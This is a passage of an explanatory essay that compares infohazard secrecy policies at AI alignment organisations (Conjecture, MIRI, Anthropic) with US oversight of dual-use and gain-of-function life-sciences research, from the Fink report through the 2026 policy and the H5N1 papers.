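One commenter doubted that anyone could write such a policy in advance, since new insights are almost by definition unexpected, but still wanted researchers to talk to a few senior colleagues before publishing. The least cautious organisation, rather than the least cautious individual, would then determine what became public. This reduces the number of people who can act alone, but the unilateralist's curse still operates between organisations. The same commenter suggested publishing mildly worrying work without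 publicity, or even under a pseudonym, because so many AI papers appear that most attract little notice. Another reader pointed out that software for comparing writing styles might later expose the author and draw attention to the paper.

Kosoy replied that general rules could at least direct researchers to the right considerations. She suggested ranking results by how far they supply something still missing for transformative AI, how practical they are and how surprising they are. A small, impractical improvement on a known idea would raise no concern, while a surprising, practical method that might supply a whole missing ingredient would rank near the top. She admitted that a list of the missing ingredients might itself be an infohazard, and that a secret list would be much harder to debate.

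Another critic argued that researchers from the wider AI field should help write any guidelines, partly because rules from outsiders would make them defensive. Kosoy answered that she wanted rules only for alignment researchers. She believed that most of what the wider field did was actively harmful, and she wanted to withhold results from that field. Her position is consistent, but it excludes many of the people best able to judge whether a result would make AI more capable. The rules would be voluntary. Researchers who pledged to follow them would gain some trust, and those who were trusted enough might see unpublished work.

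Ruthenis's 2023 rule protects whatever a colleague considers an exfohazard, and it needs no committee or pledge. The rationale is that researchers have very different ideas of how AI could become dangerous and nobody knows whose are closest to the truth, so a listener who relies only on his own view may leak something that really is dangerous. The rule exempts anything the listener already knew or later discovers himself.

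One reader objected that the rule still seemed to give strangers a veto. If Alice told someone about her research and Bob, who was not involved, considered it dangerous, the listener would apparently have to keep quiet. The reader called this a terrible policy, because someone can be found to object to almost anything. Ruthenis confirmed that only the person who shares the information can require secrecy, so Bob's opinion would not bind anyone. The reader then stated the rule more exactly. If someone who thinks *X* is exfohazardous tells you *X*, and you would not otherwise have known it before time *t*, you must not tell anyone before *t*.

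This version answers the objection about strangers, but nobody can observe *t*. A recipient who wants to publish has a motive to believe that he would have found the idea soon anyway. Ruthenis acknowledged that the idea may also influence a researcher half-consciously, so that he rediscovers it and wrongly thinks the escape clause applies.

### Conjecture's procedure

The most detailed public procedure is Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Conjecture, an AI alignment company, expected some of its research to reveal ways of making AI more capable. The policy covers only information that could directly advance artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. It does not cover facts that would merely embarrass the company.

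Conjecture gave five examples of information that staff should presume to be hazardous. Three are new ways to train AI models faster, whether code, a technique, or a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two are the news that Conjecture is using a published technique for faster training and the news that it is interested in using one. Both are what Bostrom called attention hazards, because competitors can learn from them which of many public ideas are worth trying.

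When a project begins at Conjecture, its leader meets the company's "infohazard coordinator". They discuss what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who needs to know, and then classify it as secret, private or public. Only specific individuals may know about a secret project, and only certain groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation, may know about a private one. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Staff should start any new project in secret if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress".

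Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and what they may tell others. To add someone to a secret, a member talks to the project leader and then gives the rest of the team a chance to object. The coordinator decides if anyone objects, and can refuse even if everyone agrees. Colleagues outside the project may learn that someone is doing secret work, but nothing more.

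Making information less secret is harder. A secret project can become private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. Private information can become public only if all the members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other alignment researchers as the outsiders, but had not yet confirmed anyone. The version in Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) keeps the requirement but leaves out the names.

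The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. He also decided whether an employee who leaked a secret had done so deliberately, and he had to explain his reasoning to the others who knew the secret. The penalty for a deliberate leak was immediate dismissal. If Leahy was suspected himself, the next person in a fixed line of succession would judge the case.

Conjecture defended these restrictions with the same arithmetic that produces the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. The percentages are illustrative, but they show why a company might restrict what its own staff know.

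Readers of the policy worried most about delay. One had found that outside advisers take months to do what should take days, and suggested asking them to commit to replying within a month. The same reader wanted one person to own each decision, or at least a rule that a single objector could not block it. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them gains a veto. This is the reverse form of the curse, and Conjecture makes it worse by requiring both unanimity and outside approval. The company deliberately accepted some delay. If an employee at a meeting hears an idea related to her secret project, she can listen but must not respond until she has completed the whole process, even if she might never meet the speaker again.

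Secrecy can also isolate employees. Many of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues, and they could no longer discuss their work with all of those colleagues. Conjecture recognised that isolated people are more likely to leak. It considered giving everyone some non-secret work, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project, but promised neither.

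One reader made a more basic objection, that the policy didn't help with deciding whether a particular idea was hazardous. Apart from the five examples, the policy sets out a process and leaves the judgement to project leaders and the coordinator, without saying how likely or serious a harm must be. A test would need criteria like those in Michael Aird's *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do* (2020). His quick check considers the "potency" of a piece of information, or how much it could affect, and its "counterfactual rarity", or how unlikely others are to have it anyway. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months. In August 2026, its website still had the 2022 text, though this does not show whether its staff still follow it.

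### Secrecy by default at MIRI, and review at Anthropic

MIRI had gone further four years earlier. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as the most extreme reaction so far among AI researchers considering how to respond to possible misuse.

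Soares's main argument was that he could not predict where MIRI's attempts to clear up basic confusions about what alignment means would lead. The work might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks errors in calculations but doesn't make computers faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible. But the work might instead resemble probability theory, which doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to developing the machine learning that does. He favoured long delays because it could take years to find out which comparison was right.

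He also believed that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided certain ideas because they had not yet worked out whether they were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and worry about its effects only if they wanted to publish it. They would also spend less time explaining half-finished work to outsiders, who he thought gained little from it. *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum post, called the policy sensible because it would help researchers focus.

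Soares listed considerable drawbacks to the policy. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work deserved support. People elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall. His evidence was his staff's reports about their thinking. Those reports are relevant to how the staff felt, but they cannot show whether their ideas were better.

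In practice, the default had exceptions. One researcher who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI announced that his work would remain public by default. A defender of the policy thought that if everyone on a project agreed that a result should obviously be public, they could publish it without any bureaucracy. This is more relaxed than Conjecture's procedure, but it also requires everyone to agree.

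Jessica Taylor drew on her time in this community to argue that the word "infohazard" often conceals a conflict. She also criticised secrecy among MIRI's own staff. She recalled that managers told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that he had a secret project. Researchers were to discuss their work with an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects. If her account is accurate, MIRI lost some of the free internal discussion that Soares had presented as a benefit of keeping its research private.

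Some readers were astonished that colleague who all understood the dangers could not talk to each other. One reader replied that such rules are routine in military and intelligence work, where even people with security clearance learn only what they need to know. Taylor answered that MIRI's rule hid almost nothing useful. Staff could have said that they had a secret project without saying what it was, which is the rule Conjecture later adopted. She suspected that the stricter rule's real function was to isolate and control people. This does not follow, because managers can also write a bad rule out of excessive caution, but her comparison shows that MIRI could have protected its ideas with a less restrictive rule. Another reader suggested that some researchers had found silence simpler than remembering what they could say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory.

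*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a later dialogue on LessWrong, supports a more modest criticism. It describes the work of a small team between September 2022 and September 2023. Kwa wanted the project to become less private once the team had concrete research ideas and needed comments on them. Other participants had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms paralysed some people. They also thought it fair for senior researchers to work closely only with those who agreed to confidentiality, as long as anyone who doubted its value could decline.

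MIRI has since changed its priorities, and in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* it expected policy and communications to take precedence over research. Its earlier secrecy still affects how outsiders judge it. A reader of one of its funding appeals asked for a list of recent outputs and spending, and said that withholding most of its work might satisfy large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, someone speaking for the organisation admitted to having no comparisons that would help an outsider assess its future projects, because these would be unlike anything MIRI had tried. Past secrecy was therefore not the only obstacle to assessing its work.

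Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that it decides case by case, regards no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI. Difficult cases go to a formal infohazard review. In 2023 it also said that it rarely published capabilities research, for fear of accelerating progress. Unlike Conjecture's policy, this approach specifies what reviewers should compare, but not how much acceleration a given safety benefit can justify. A reader noted that the review procedure did not seem to be very public, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well it works. Anthropic also sells AI systems, so a reviewer who blocks a paper to slow the field down may also be protecting the company's lead.

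### The case for and against closed circles

All of these arrangements give the decision to a small group of people who trust each other. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argued for this on the grounds that researchers need to share ideas while keeping dangerous ones from spreading. An organisation that shares ideas internally but not externally can do both, provided that enough of the best researchers join and several teams inside it try different approaches. The post criticised MIRI for not living up to this potential. Conjecture hoped to get a similar benefit from cooperation between organisations, since staff can speak more freely if both sides follow the same rules.

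The main drawback of secrecy is that ideas receive less criticism. Conjecture itself estimated that 99% of ideas are not solutions but "brain food", which is valuable only when shared. A closed group can still discuss such ideas, but with fewer people, who usually already agree on a good deal. One defender of secrecy replied that solving alignment is more like a single engineering project than a field of research. A project needs only the facts that help to complete it, not everything about its subject, and small groups do complete large projects, such as compilers and game engines. The comparison is weak because programmers can run a compiler to see whether it works, but alignment researchers have no agreed test of success, so they depend much more on other people to find their mistakes.

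Outsiders also have to trust a closed group's judgements without being able to examine them. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people could not compare biological risks with AI risks, because even discussing how likely a catastrophe was might be hazardous. Newcomers then had to defer to senior people. A critic of MIRI worried in successive paragraphs that it had no good research and that it was hiding the field's best research. One of MIRI's defenders found this funny, but the two worries are less contradictory than they sound, since an outsider could not tell which was true.

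Defenders also argue that nobody has to take these judgements on faith, because the people with most at stake, those deciding whether to join such a group, can read its leaders' public writings and talk to former colleagues. This is reasonable advice for a prospective employee with the right contacts. It is less useful to someone without them, and no use to the public, which would bear the consequences if the group suppressed a valuable safety result or released a dangerous one.

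Researchers with conventional training are especially likely to be left out. MIRI did not require a doctorate or experience in machine learning, and it warned applicants that many people found its outlook strange and that some never stopped finding it strange. Academic scientists depend on publications to get jobs and funding, so secret work hurts their careers. Kosoy would have left the wider AI field out of the discussion. Excluding these people makes it easier for a group to trust its members, but it also makes the members more likely to share the same mistaken beliefs, which is when a vote among them is least useful.

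A closed circle could reduce this problem by consulting, in confidence, a few outsiders who disagree with it. Conjecture's policy allowed for some outside opinions, but only at publication, and the intended advisers were all prominent in alignment research. The policy required no outside approval to start a project in secret or keep it secret indefinitely.

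## How US oversight of dual-use life-sciences research works

US biologists who work with dangerous pathogens have less freedom to settle such questions among themselves. Since 2012, the federal government has required review of some of their projects as a condition of funding. It has rewritten the rules several times, most recently in July 2026. Laboratories that take no federal money have mostly been exempt from these rules, but they must still obey the laws on who may possess the most dangerous pathogens.

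### The Fink report and its list of experiments

The rules grew out of *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Most people call it the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee that wrote it. In 2001 somebody had mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and scientists were arguing over whether published experiments could help terrorists carry out worse attacks.

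The committee identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern". It wanted informed scientists and doctors to discuss any such experiment before anybody carried it out, or at least before anybody published it in full, but it did not propose a ban. The biosafety committees that universities already ran for genetic engineering would do much of this review. Scientists and journals would still decide what to publish.

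The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 on the committee's recommendation. The board, a panel of outside experts, advises federal agencies but cannot stop an experiment or block a paper. In 2007 it proposed separating dual-use research of concern (DURC) from dual-use research in general, so that reviewers could concentrate on the small share of research that someone could most easily misuse.

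The government adopted the idea in March 2012, while officials were debating two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Its policy contained a new list of seven experimental effects, which overlaps heavily with the Fink report's:

| Fink report (2004) | 2012 and 2014 policies |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness without a clinical or agricultural justification |
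| Making a pathogen resist antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Making an agent resist useful preventive or therapeutic treatments, or evade detection |
| Helping a pathogen to evade diagnosis or detection | Included with resistance to treatment |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Making an agent's consequences more harmful |
| Making a pathogen more transmissible | Making an agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate |
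| Changing which species a pathogen infects | Changing which hosts or tissues an agent infects |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate item |
| No equivalent | Making a host population more susceptible |
| No equivalent | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent on the government's list |

### The 2012 definition of DURC

An experiment that could produce one of these effects counted as DURC only if it also met the definition. DURC was life-sciences research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield results that someone could directly misapply to pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences". Those results could be products or technologies, but also knowledge or information alone. The threat could be to public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, military equipment and supplies, or national security.

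"Reasonably anticipated" meant that reviewers judged a project by what scientists knew at the time. The mere possibility of danger was not enough, but the researcher did not have to intend the dangerous result. Suppose a team deleted a gene to weaken a bacterium, and the bacterium unexpectedly became more lethal. If no earlier research pointed to this outcome, the project was not DURC when it began. It could become DURC once the result came in, so researchers had to keep reassessing their work after it passed review.

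"Directly misapplied" excluded research that would need much more work before anyone could do harm with it. A study of how a virus attaches to human cells might eventually help someone make a more infectious strain, but only after many more experiments. A paper describing a strain that already has the dangerous property leaves much less work to do. Because the definition covered knowledge and information, a paper could be misapplied as well as a physical sample. However, the definition did not specify who might misapply the research, and a result that an experienced virologist could use directly might be useless to an amateur.

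"Significant threat" refers to how severe the harm would be, and "broad potential consequences" to how widespread. A new way to poison one person would be lethal but would not have broad consequences. A virus that gave millions of people a slightly longer cold would have them, but it would hardly be a significant threat. The definition also covered harm to animals. Foot-and-mouth disease, for example, rarely infects people, but an outbreak can lead a country to slaughter millions of farm animals.

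None of the qualifiers was quantified, and reviewers needed no evidence that anyone wanted to misuse the result. Two competent committees could therefore reach different conclusions about the same project.

### One project under the 2014 procedure

Under the 2012 policy, funding agencies looked for dual-use research of concern (DURC) by reading proposals and progress reports. Universities are much closer to the daily work in the laboratory, so the September 2014 policy involved them too. They had a year to comply, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2014), the main federal funder of medical research.

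The policy covered 15 agents and toxins, including the plague bacterium, the Ebola virus, both forms of the smallpox virus and botulinum toxin. Suppose a university laboratory wanted to learn how the plague bacterium might become resistant to an antibiotic that doctors use against it. The lead researcher (the principal investigator) would have had to tell the university's review committee, the IRE, that her project used a listed agent. She would also have had to say which of the seven effects, which include resistance to treatment, she thought it might produce. If she had asked the same question about an unlisted bacterium, the policy would not have required a review.

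The IRE then checked her assessment. She could answer its questions but could not take part in the decision. If the IRE agreed that the work could be expected to produce resistance, it then decided whether the project met the definition of DURC. A plague strain that resisted one drug would pose a smaller threat if several other drugs worked equally well. If the antibiotic was the main treatment, and the paper would show exactly which changes make the strain resistant, the IRE would have good reason to call the project DURC.

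The university had to report the outcome to the funding agency within 30 days, even if the IRE had found that the project was not DURC, so that the agency could disagree. For a DURC project, the IRE also weighed the risks against the benefits and had 90 days to send the agency a draft plan for reducing the risks. The agency was supposed to finalize the plan within 60 days of receiving the draft. The plan might require the team to use a strain that cannot cause disease, restrict who could enter the laboratory, confirm that other antibiotics still worked, or agree in advance how to publish. The university reviewed the plan at least once a year.

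Such a plan was meant to let the research continue more safely. If no plan could reduce the risks enough, the 2012 policy allowed the agencies to classify the research, refuse or end its funding, or ask the researchers to voluntarily remove details from a paper.

The list of agents made the system predictable, since most biologists could easily see that it didn't apply to them. But a list can include only dangers that someone has already thought of. No coronavirus was among the 15 agents, so experiments on the virus that causes COVID-19 fell outside the DURC policies, although separate guidance from 2017 covered some work on pathogens that might cause pandemics. The procedure also relied on universities to judge projects that brought them money and prestige. The funding agency checked their judgments, but it might already have decided that a project was worth paying for.

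### Why the 2024 policy never took full effect

In May 2024 the government issued a policy that merged the DURC rules with the 2017 guidance. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes the policy's two categories, DURC (Category 1) and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, or PEPP (Category 2). The policy also barred federal funding for either category in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

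Category 1 kept the idea of DURC but applied it to far more agents, including every pathogen and toxin whose possession the government already regulated. The list of experimental effects grew from seven to nine. Category 2 covered research that could be expected to create a pathogen able to spread widely among people, or to make such a pathogen more dangerous. Institutions and funding agencies would oversee Category 1 research, while Category 2 projects also needed a department-level government review before they could be funded. The policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design such a pathogen or a new toxin.

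NIH planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. Its prospects were already uncertain because the incoming Trump administration had told agencies in January to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* noted. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the policy. Two days later, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying it out.

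By then, universities had written procedures for rules that their largest funder no longer intended to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that, by 9 May, no agency other than NIH had told institutions how it would carry out the order. It suggested that Congress might examine how institutions were supposed to apply the order to current projects.

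Under the order, new restrictions were due within a few months. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the deadlines had passed without a policy by mid-September 2025. It also found signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses, although NIH had announced in its June *Implementation Update* (2025) that it was taking steps to end or suspend research covered by the order.

### The 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

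The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Its central category is dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF) rather than DURC. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Much of it is harmless, but the government will no longer fund the part it classes as dangerous, at home or abroad.

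Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes in a biological agent, and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, observed that most of the outcomes go back to the Fink report, though they are closer to the seven effects listed in the 2012 policy. The new list drops the exception for work on immunity that has a clinical or agricultural justification, and expressly covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in nature. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the policy and took it to forbid everything in the seven categories. That overstates its scope, because research must also meet the condition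 about consequences.

"Potential DGOF" is research that could produce one of the outcomes and have such consequences, but whose dangers are less certain. It can receive federal money only after an independent third-party review body has checked that it is not DGOF. Research counts as "potential" only if relevant experts expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

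The plague project would now face a longer process. Before applying for money, the principal investigator must decide whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to her conclusion in writing. If she thinks it may be either, she and the IRE prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. A university official certifies that the application is accurate. If the agency is interested in funding the project, she and the IRE write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, which go to the review body. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days, where practicable, and the agency then decides.

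In 2014, the plan could set out how to do DURC safely. Under the US government's 2026 policy, it must change the experiments so that no DGOF takes place. A team that deliberately tried to make the plague bacterium resistant to its main treatment would be seeking one of the seven outcomes. If the possible consequences were serious enough, no extra locks or training would make the project eligible. The team might still get funding for a different study, such as one on a harmless relative of the bacterium.

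### The review body, attestations and penalties

A single review body will serve all federal agencies. Its members will include officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, biosecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The body must publish their names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations. Law-enforcement and intelligence agencies will be able to give it information. These rules make the body more independent of a project than the researcher's own university could be, but it is less independent of the government because the funding agencies set it up, some of its members are officials, and its advice does not bind the agency funding the research.

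The heads of research agencies can request a decision within 30 days if a project is critical to national security or results directly from a declared public-health or agricultural emergency. They must first consult the White House, and they must believe that the benefits exceed the risks. This faster route is for projects that need the body's review and does not lift the ban on DGOF.

Even when proposed research seems safe, institutions and principal investigators must attest that it does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biological societies. The review body can audit up to a quarter of these attestations each year. If unexpected results mean the work may meet the definition, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

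An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The same penalties can follow if a principal investigator fails to recognise and report unplanned dangerous gain-of-function research. The government may treat one researcher's violation as her employer's. Every grant must also include a clause stating that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the law on defrauding the government, and the clause makes it easier to sue over a false attestation. The 2014 policy also allowed agencies to cut off funding, but the new penalties are more specific and cover individual mistakes.

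They may also change how researchers fill out the form. A biologist who is unsure has little to gain by calling her project safe if an auditor might later disagree. She is likely to report it as potential DGOF or choose another subject. The government wants some of that caution, but the review body could receive many projects that do not need its attention.

The government can also attach conditions to a grant on how the team handles information. A risk plan may restrict how the team shares its results, and may require it to contact a journal before submitting a manuscript. The policy only advises journals, and editors who ignore the advice face no penalty under it. The government suggests that journals consider setting up procedures for papers on potential DGOF, and that editors could review such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks authors to identify such research in their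 cover letters, federally funded authors must describe their precautions and the status of the IRE's review.

The ban mostly does not cover privately funded research, because the government would need new legislation to stop it. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must still look for such work in their own laboratories and report it each year. The government encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent procedures, and warns that failing to do so may hurt any later application for federal funding.

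### From lists of agents to judged risk

The government's most important change in method was to drop the list of agents, which it calls a move from a list-based approach to one based on risk. The seven outcomes are still a list, but they now apply to any microbe or infectious material that can harm a living organism, and to toxins from living things. An unfamiliar virus no longer escapes review just because it isn't on a list of agents. This matters particularly for newly designed organisms, which nobody could have listed in advance.

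The disadvantage is that reviewers must interpret much more. Under the 2014 policy, a biologist could check a list of 15 agents and toxins. She now has to predict whether an experiment might cause substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The new policy gives examples of such harm, such as a surge of patients that prevents hospitals from working properly, but sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. It also does not define the "substantial risk" that separates DGOF from potential DGOF.

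The policy treats benefits inconsistently too. It describes DGOF as research that nobody should ever do. But a footnote to the definition recognises that some research will contribute to treatments and vaccines, and says reviewers should weigh this against the possible harm. A researcher might therefore argue that her experiment is valuable enough not to count as DGOF, while a stricter reviewer could reply that no benefit can justify work in a forbidden category.

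The US government presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Scientists' reactions were mixed. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would complicate the rules. The policy does replace several overlapping documents with one, but its definition is at least as subjective as the old one. The critics are right that this makes the policy's effect hard to predict.

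*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for DGOF and a transparent procedure for applying them. Its intended users include human experts and AI systems that would assist with reviews. Objective criteria would make decisions more consistent, but overly rigid ones could bring back the gaps that the move away from lists was meant to close.

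### Information hazards in the 2026 policy

The policy also uses Bostrom's term "information hazard". Its definition of significant negative societal consequences includes substantially negative effects "which could include an information hazard". Principal investigators must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks alongside biological and physical ones. The policy does not define "information hazard", "informational" or "epistemic".

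The most natural reading is that a project can be too dangerous because of what others would learn from it. Work on a modified virus might be DGOF even if the laboratory could guarantee that the virus would never escape, since the published method could let somebody else make it. This is less new than the wording suggests, because the DURC definition already covered misuse of knowledge. But under this reading, a researcher cannot argue that good containment deals with every serious risk.

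A project does not fall under the ban just because it creates an information hazard. It must involve a biological agent and one of the seven outcomes. If somebody collected scattered public facts about existing pathogens into a manual, Bostrom would call it an information hazard, but it would not be DGOF because the writer has not changed any organism.

Bostrom used "information hazard" to mean a risk, so the term also fits awkwardly in the policy's list of effects that research could have. If reviewers counted every such risk, a very large share of work on pathogens would qualify. The requirement that the effect be substantially negative should prevent this, but reviewers will have to work out how to measure the harm of a paper that nobody has yet misused.

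### Purely computational research

The policy applies to proposals that include creating or modifying an agent based on computational work, if the agent would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF. Purely computational research is "not prohibited", even if its purpose is to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". That term covers research in certain foreign countries and research outside the United States by certain institutions and individuals, which the government has yet to list.

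Under the ban, a university team can still train an AI model to propose genetic changes to viruses, run it and publish the designs. The ban applies if the team seeks funding to make one of those viruses in a laboratory and doing so would count as DGOF. The same computational project could not receive federal funds in a country of concern, even if nobody planned to make a virus. The restriction on computational work therefore depends on who does it and where, not on how dangerous the model is.

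The team may still have to submit an attestation. The policy requires one for every life-sciences proposal, and it defines life-sciences research to include bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data. A modeller would presumably have to attest that her project is not DGOF, which should be easy if she never handles a biological agent.

Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without calling for a ban on its use in hazardous biological projects. Instead, the White House science office will bring several agencies together to keep watch on developments involving both biology and AI. This is weaker in one respect than the 2024 policy, which encouraged institutions to oversee dangerous computer models.

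The case for drawing the line at the laboratory is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, many designs would fail if made, and a ban on modelling could obstruct vaccine research. However, people who never apply for a US grant can use a published model or design. Another federal policy addresses part of this gap by controlling the supply of synthetic DNA. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, NIH guidance from November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy such material from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, starting in July 2027. That requirement is unlikely to cover a wrongdoer, because it applies to buyers with federal funding.

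### What has taken effect

The agencies must set up the new system before it can work. They had 90 days from 20 July 2026, until 18 October, to establish the review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. The policy also allows government departments 180 days to issue guidance specific to their own missions. Universities have the same 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up an IRE and appoint an official contact.

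On 24 November 2026, a week after the deadline for guidance, Harvard Medical School's list still showed NIH's guidance as awaited and advised institutions to keep watching for it. Its entry on the policy did not mention the review body starting work. There was no clear sign by then that either the guidance or the body had appeared. However, a university's list cannot prove that they had not, and this one might have missed a later announcement because its newest item was from 16 November.

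The delay affects research that the government might eventually approve. Projects flagged as potential DGOF under the 2025 order remain paused, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the agency can process them only once both the guidance and the review body exist. Until then, no one can review even a strong case for a project, so potential DGOF is in practice banned just as DGOF is.

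### Where the term DURC survives

US funding policy no longer uses DURC as a category, but a House bill introduced in March 2025 would define the term in law and create a Life Sciences Research Security Board (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says bills introduced that month in both chambers would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. Such a board would have more power than the 2026 review body, which can only make recommendations.

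The World Health Organization (WHO) also still uses the term DURC but defines it more loosely, as research that is intended to bring a clear benefit but that someone could easily misapply to do harm. Its definition has no list of agents or effects and does not require the threat to be significant or broad. The WHO says DURC usually refers to the life sciences, but that the same principles can apply to other fields, including engineering and information technology.

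## What happened when dual-use review was tested

The US government issued its 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) during a dispute over two bird flu papers. Reviewers had very little power over the publication of those papers. Six years later, a paper on horsepox exposed a different gap, because the policy would not have covered that research even if it had been done in the United States. Both cases drew a lot of attention, but most dual-use review is routine, and there is much less evidence about how well routine review works.

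### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached similar conclusions. The US government had funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, a study of the controversy. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

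Other flu researchers, journal editors and peer reviewers therefore knew of the work before any security body assessed it. The journals, their reviewers and the US government all recognised the danger, and the government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, for advice. In December, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

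The US health department agreed with the advice and passed it to the authors and editors. Its statement, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), described the recommendations as "non-binding". The government had few ways to go further. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could either classify the results of basic research or leave scientists free to publish them. Classification was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories, and export controls were the only option between classification and free publication.

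Both journals held the papers back anyway. On 20 January 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers announced that they would suspend this type of experiment for 60 days, although nobody had ordered them to. The pause ended up lasting a year, according to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

Meanwhile, US officials were looking for a way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need for them, a form of managed access. In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, some of them directly involved in the research, to discuss this and other practical questions. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security and concluded that shortened versions were not workable. No system existed for deciding who could see the details or for keeping them confidential across many countries. Specialists could also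 work out what was missing, because the methods were not new.

The group preferred full publication, but only after the safety questions had been reviewed and there was a plan for explaining the research to the public. Its conclusions were not binding. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* identifies the same obstacle to managed access: one laboratory was in the Netherlands, one of the journals was international, and no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the details.

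The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the data would damage international cooperation on flu.

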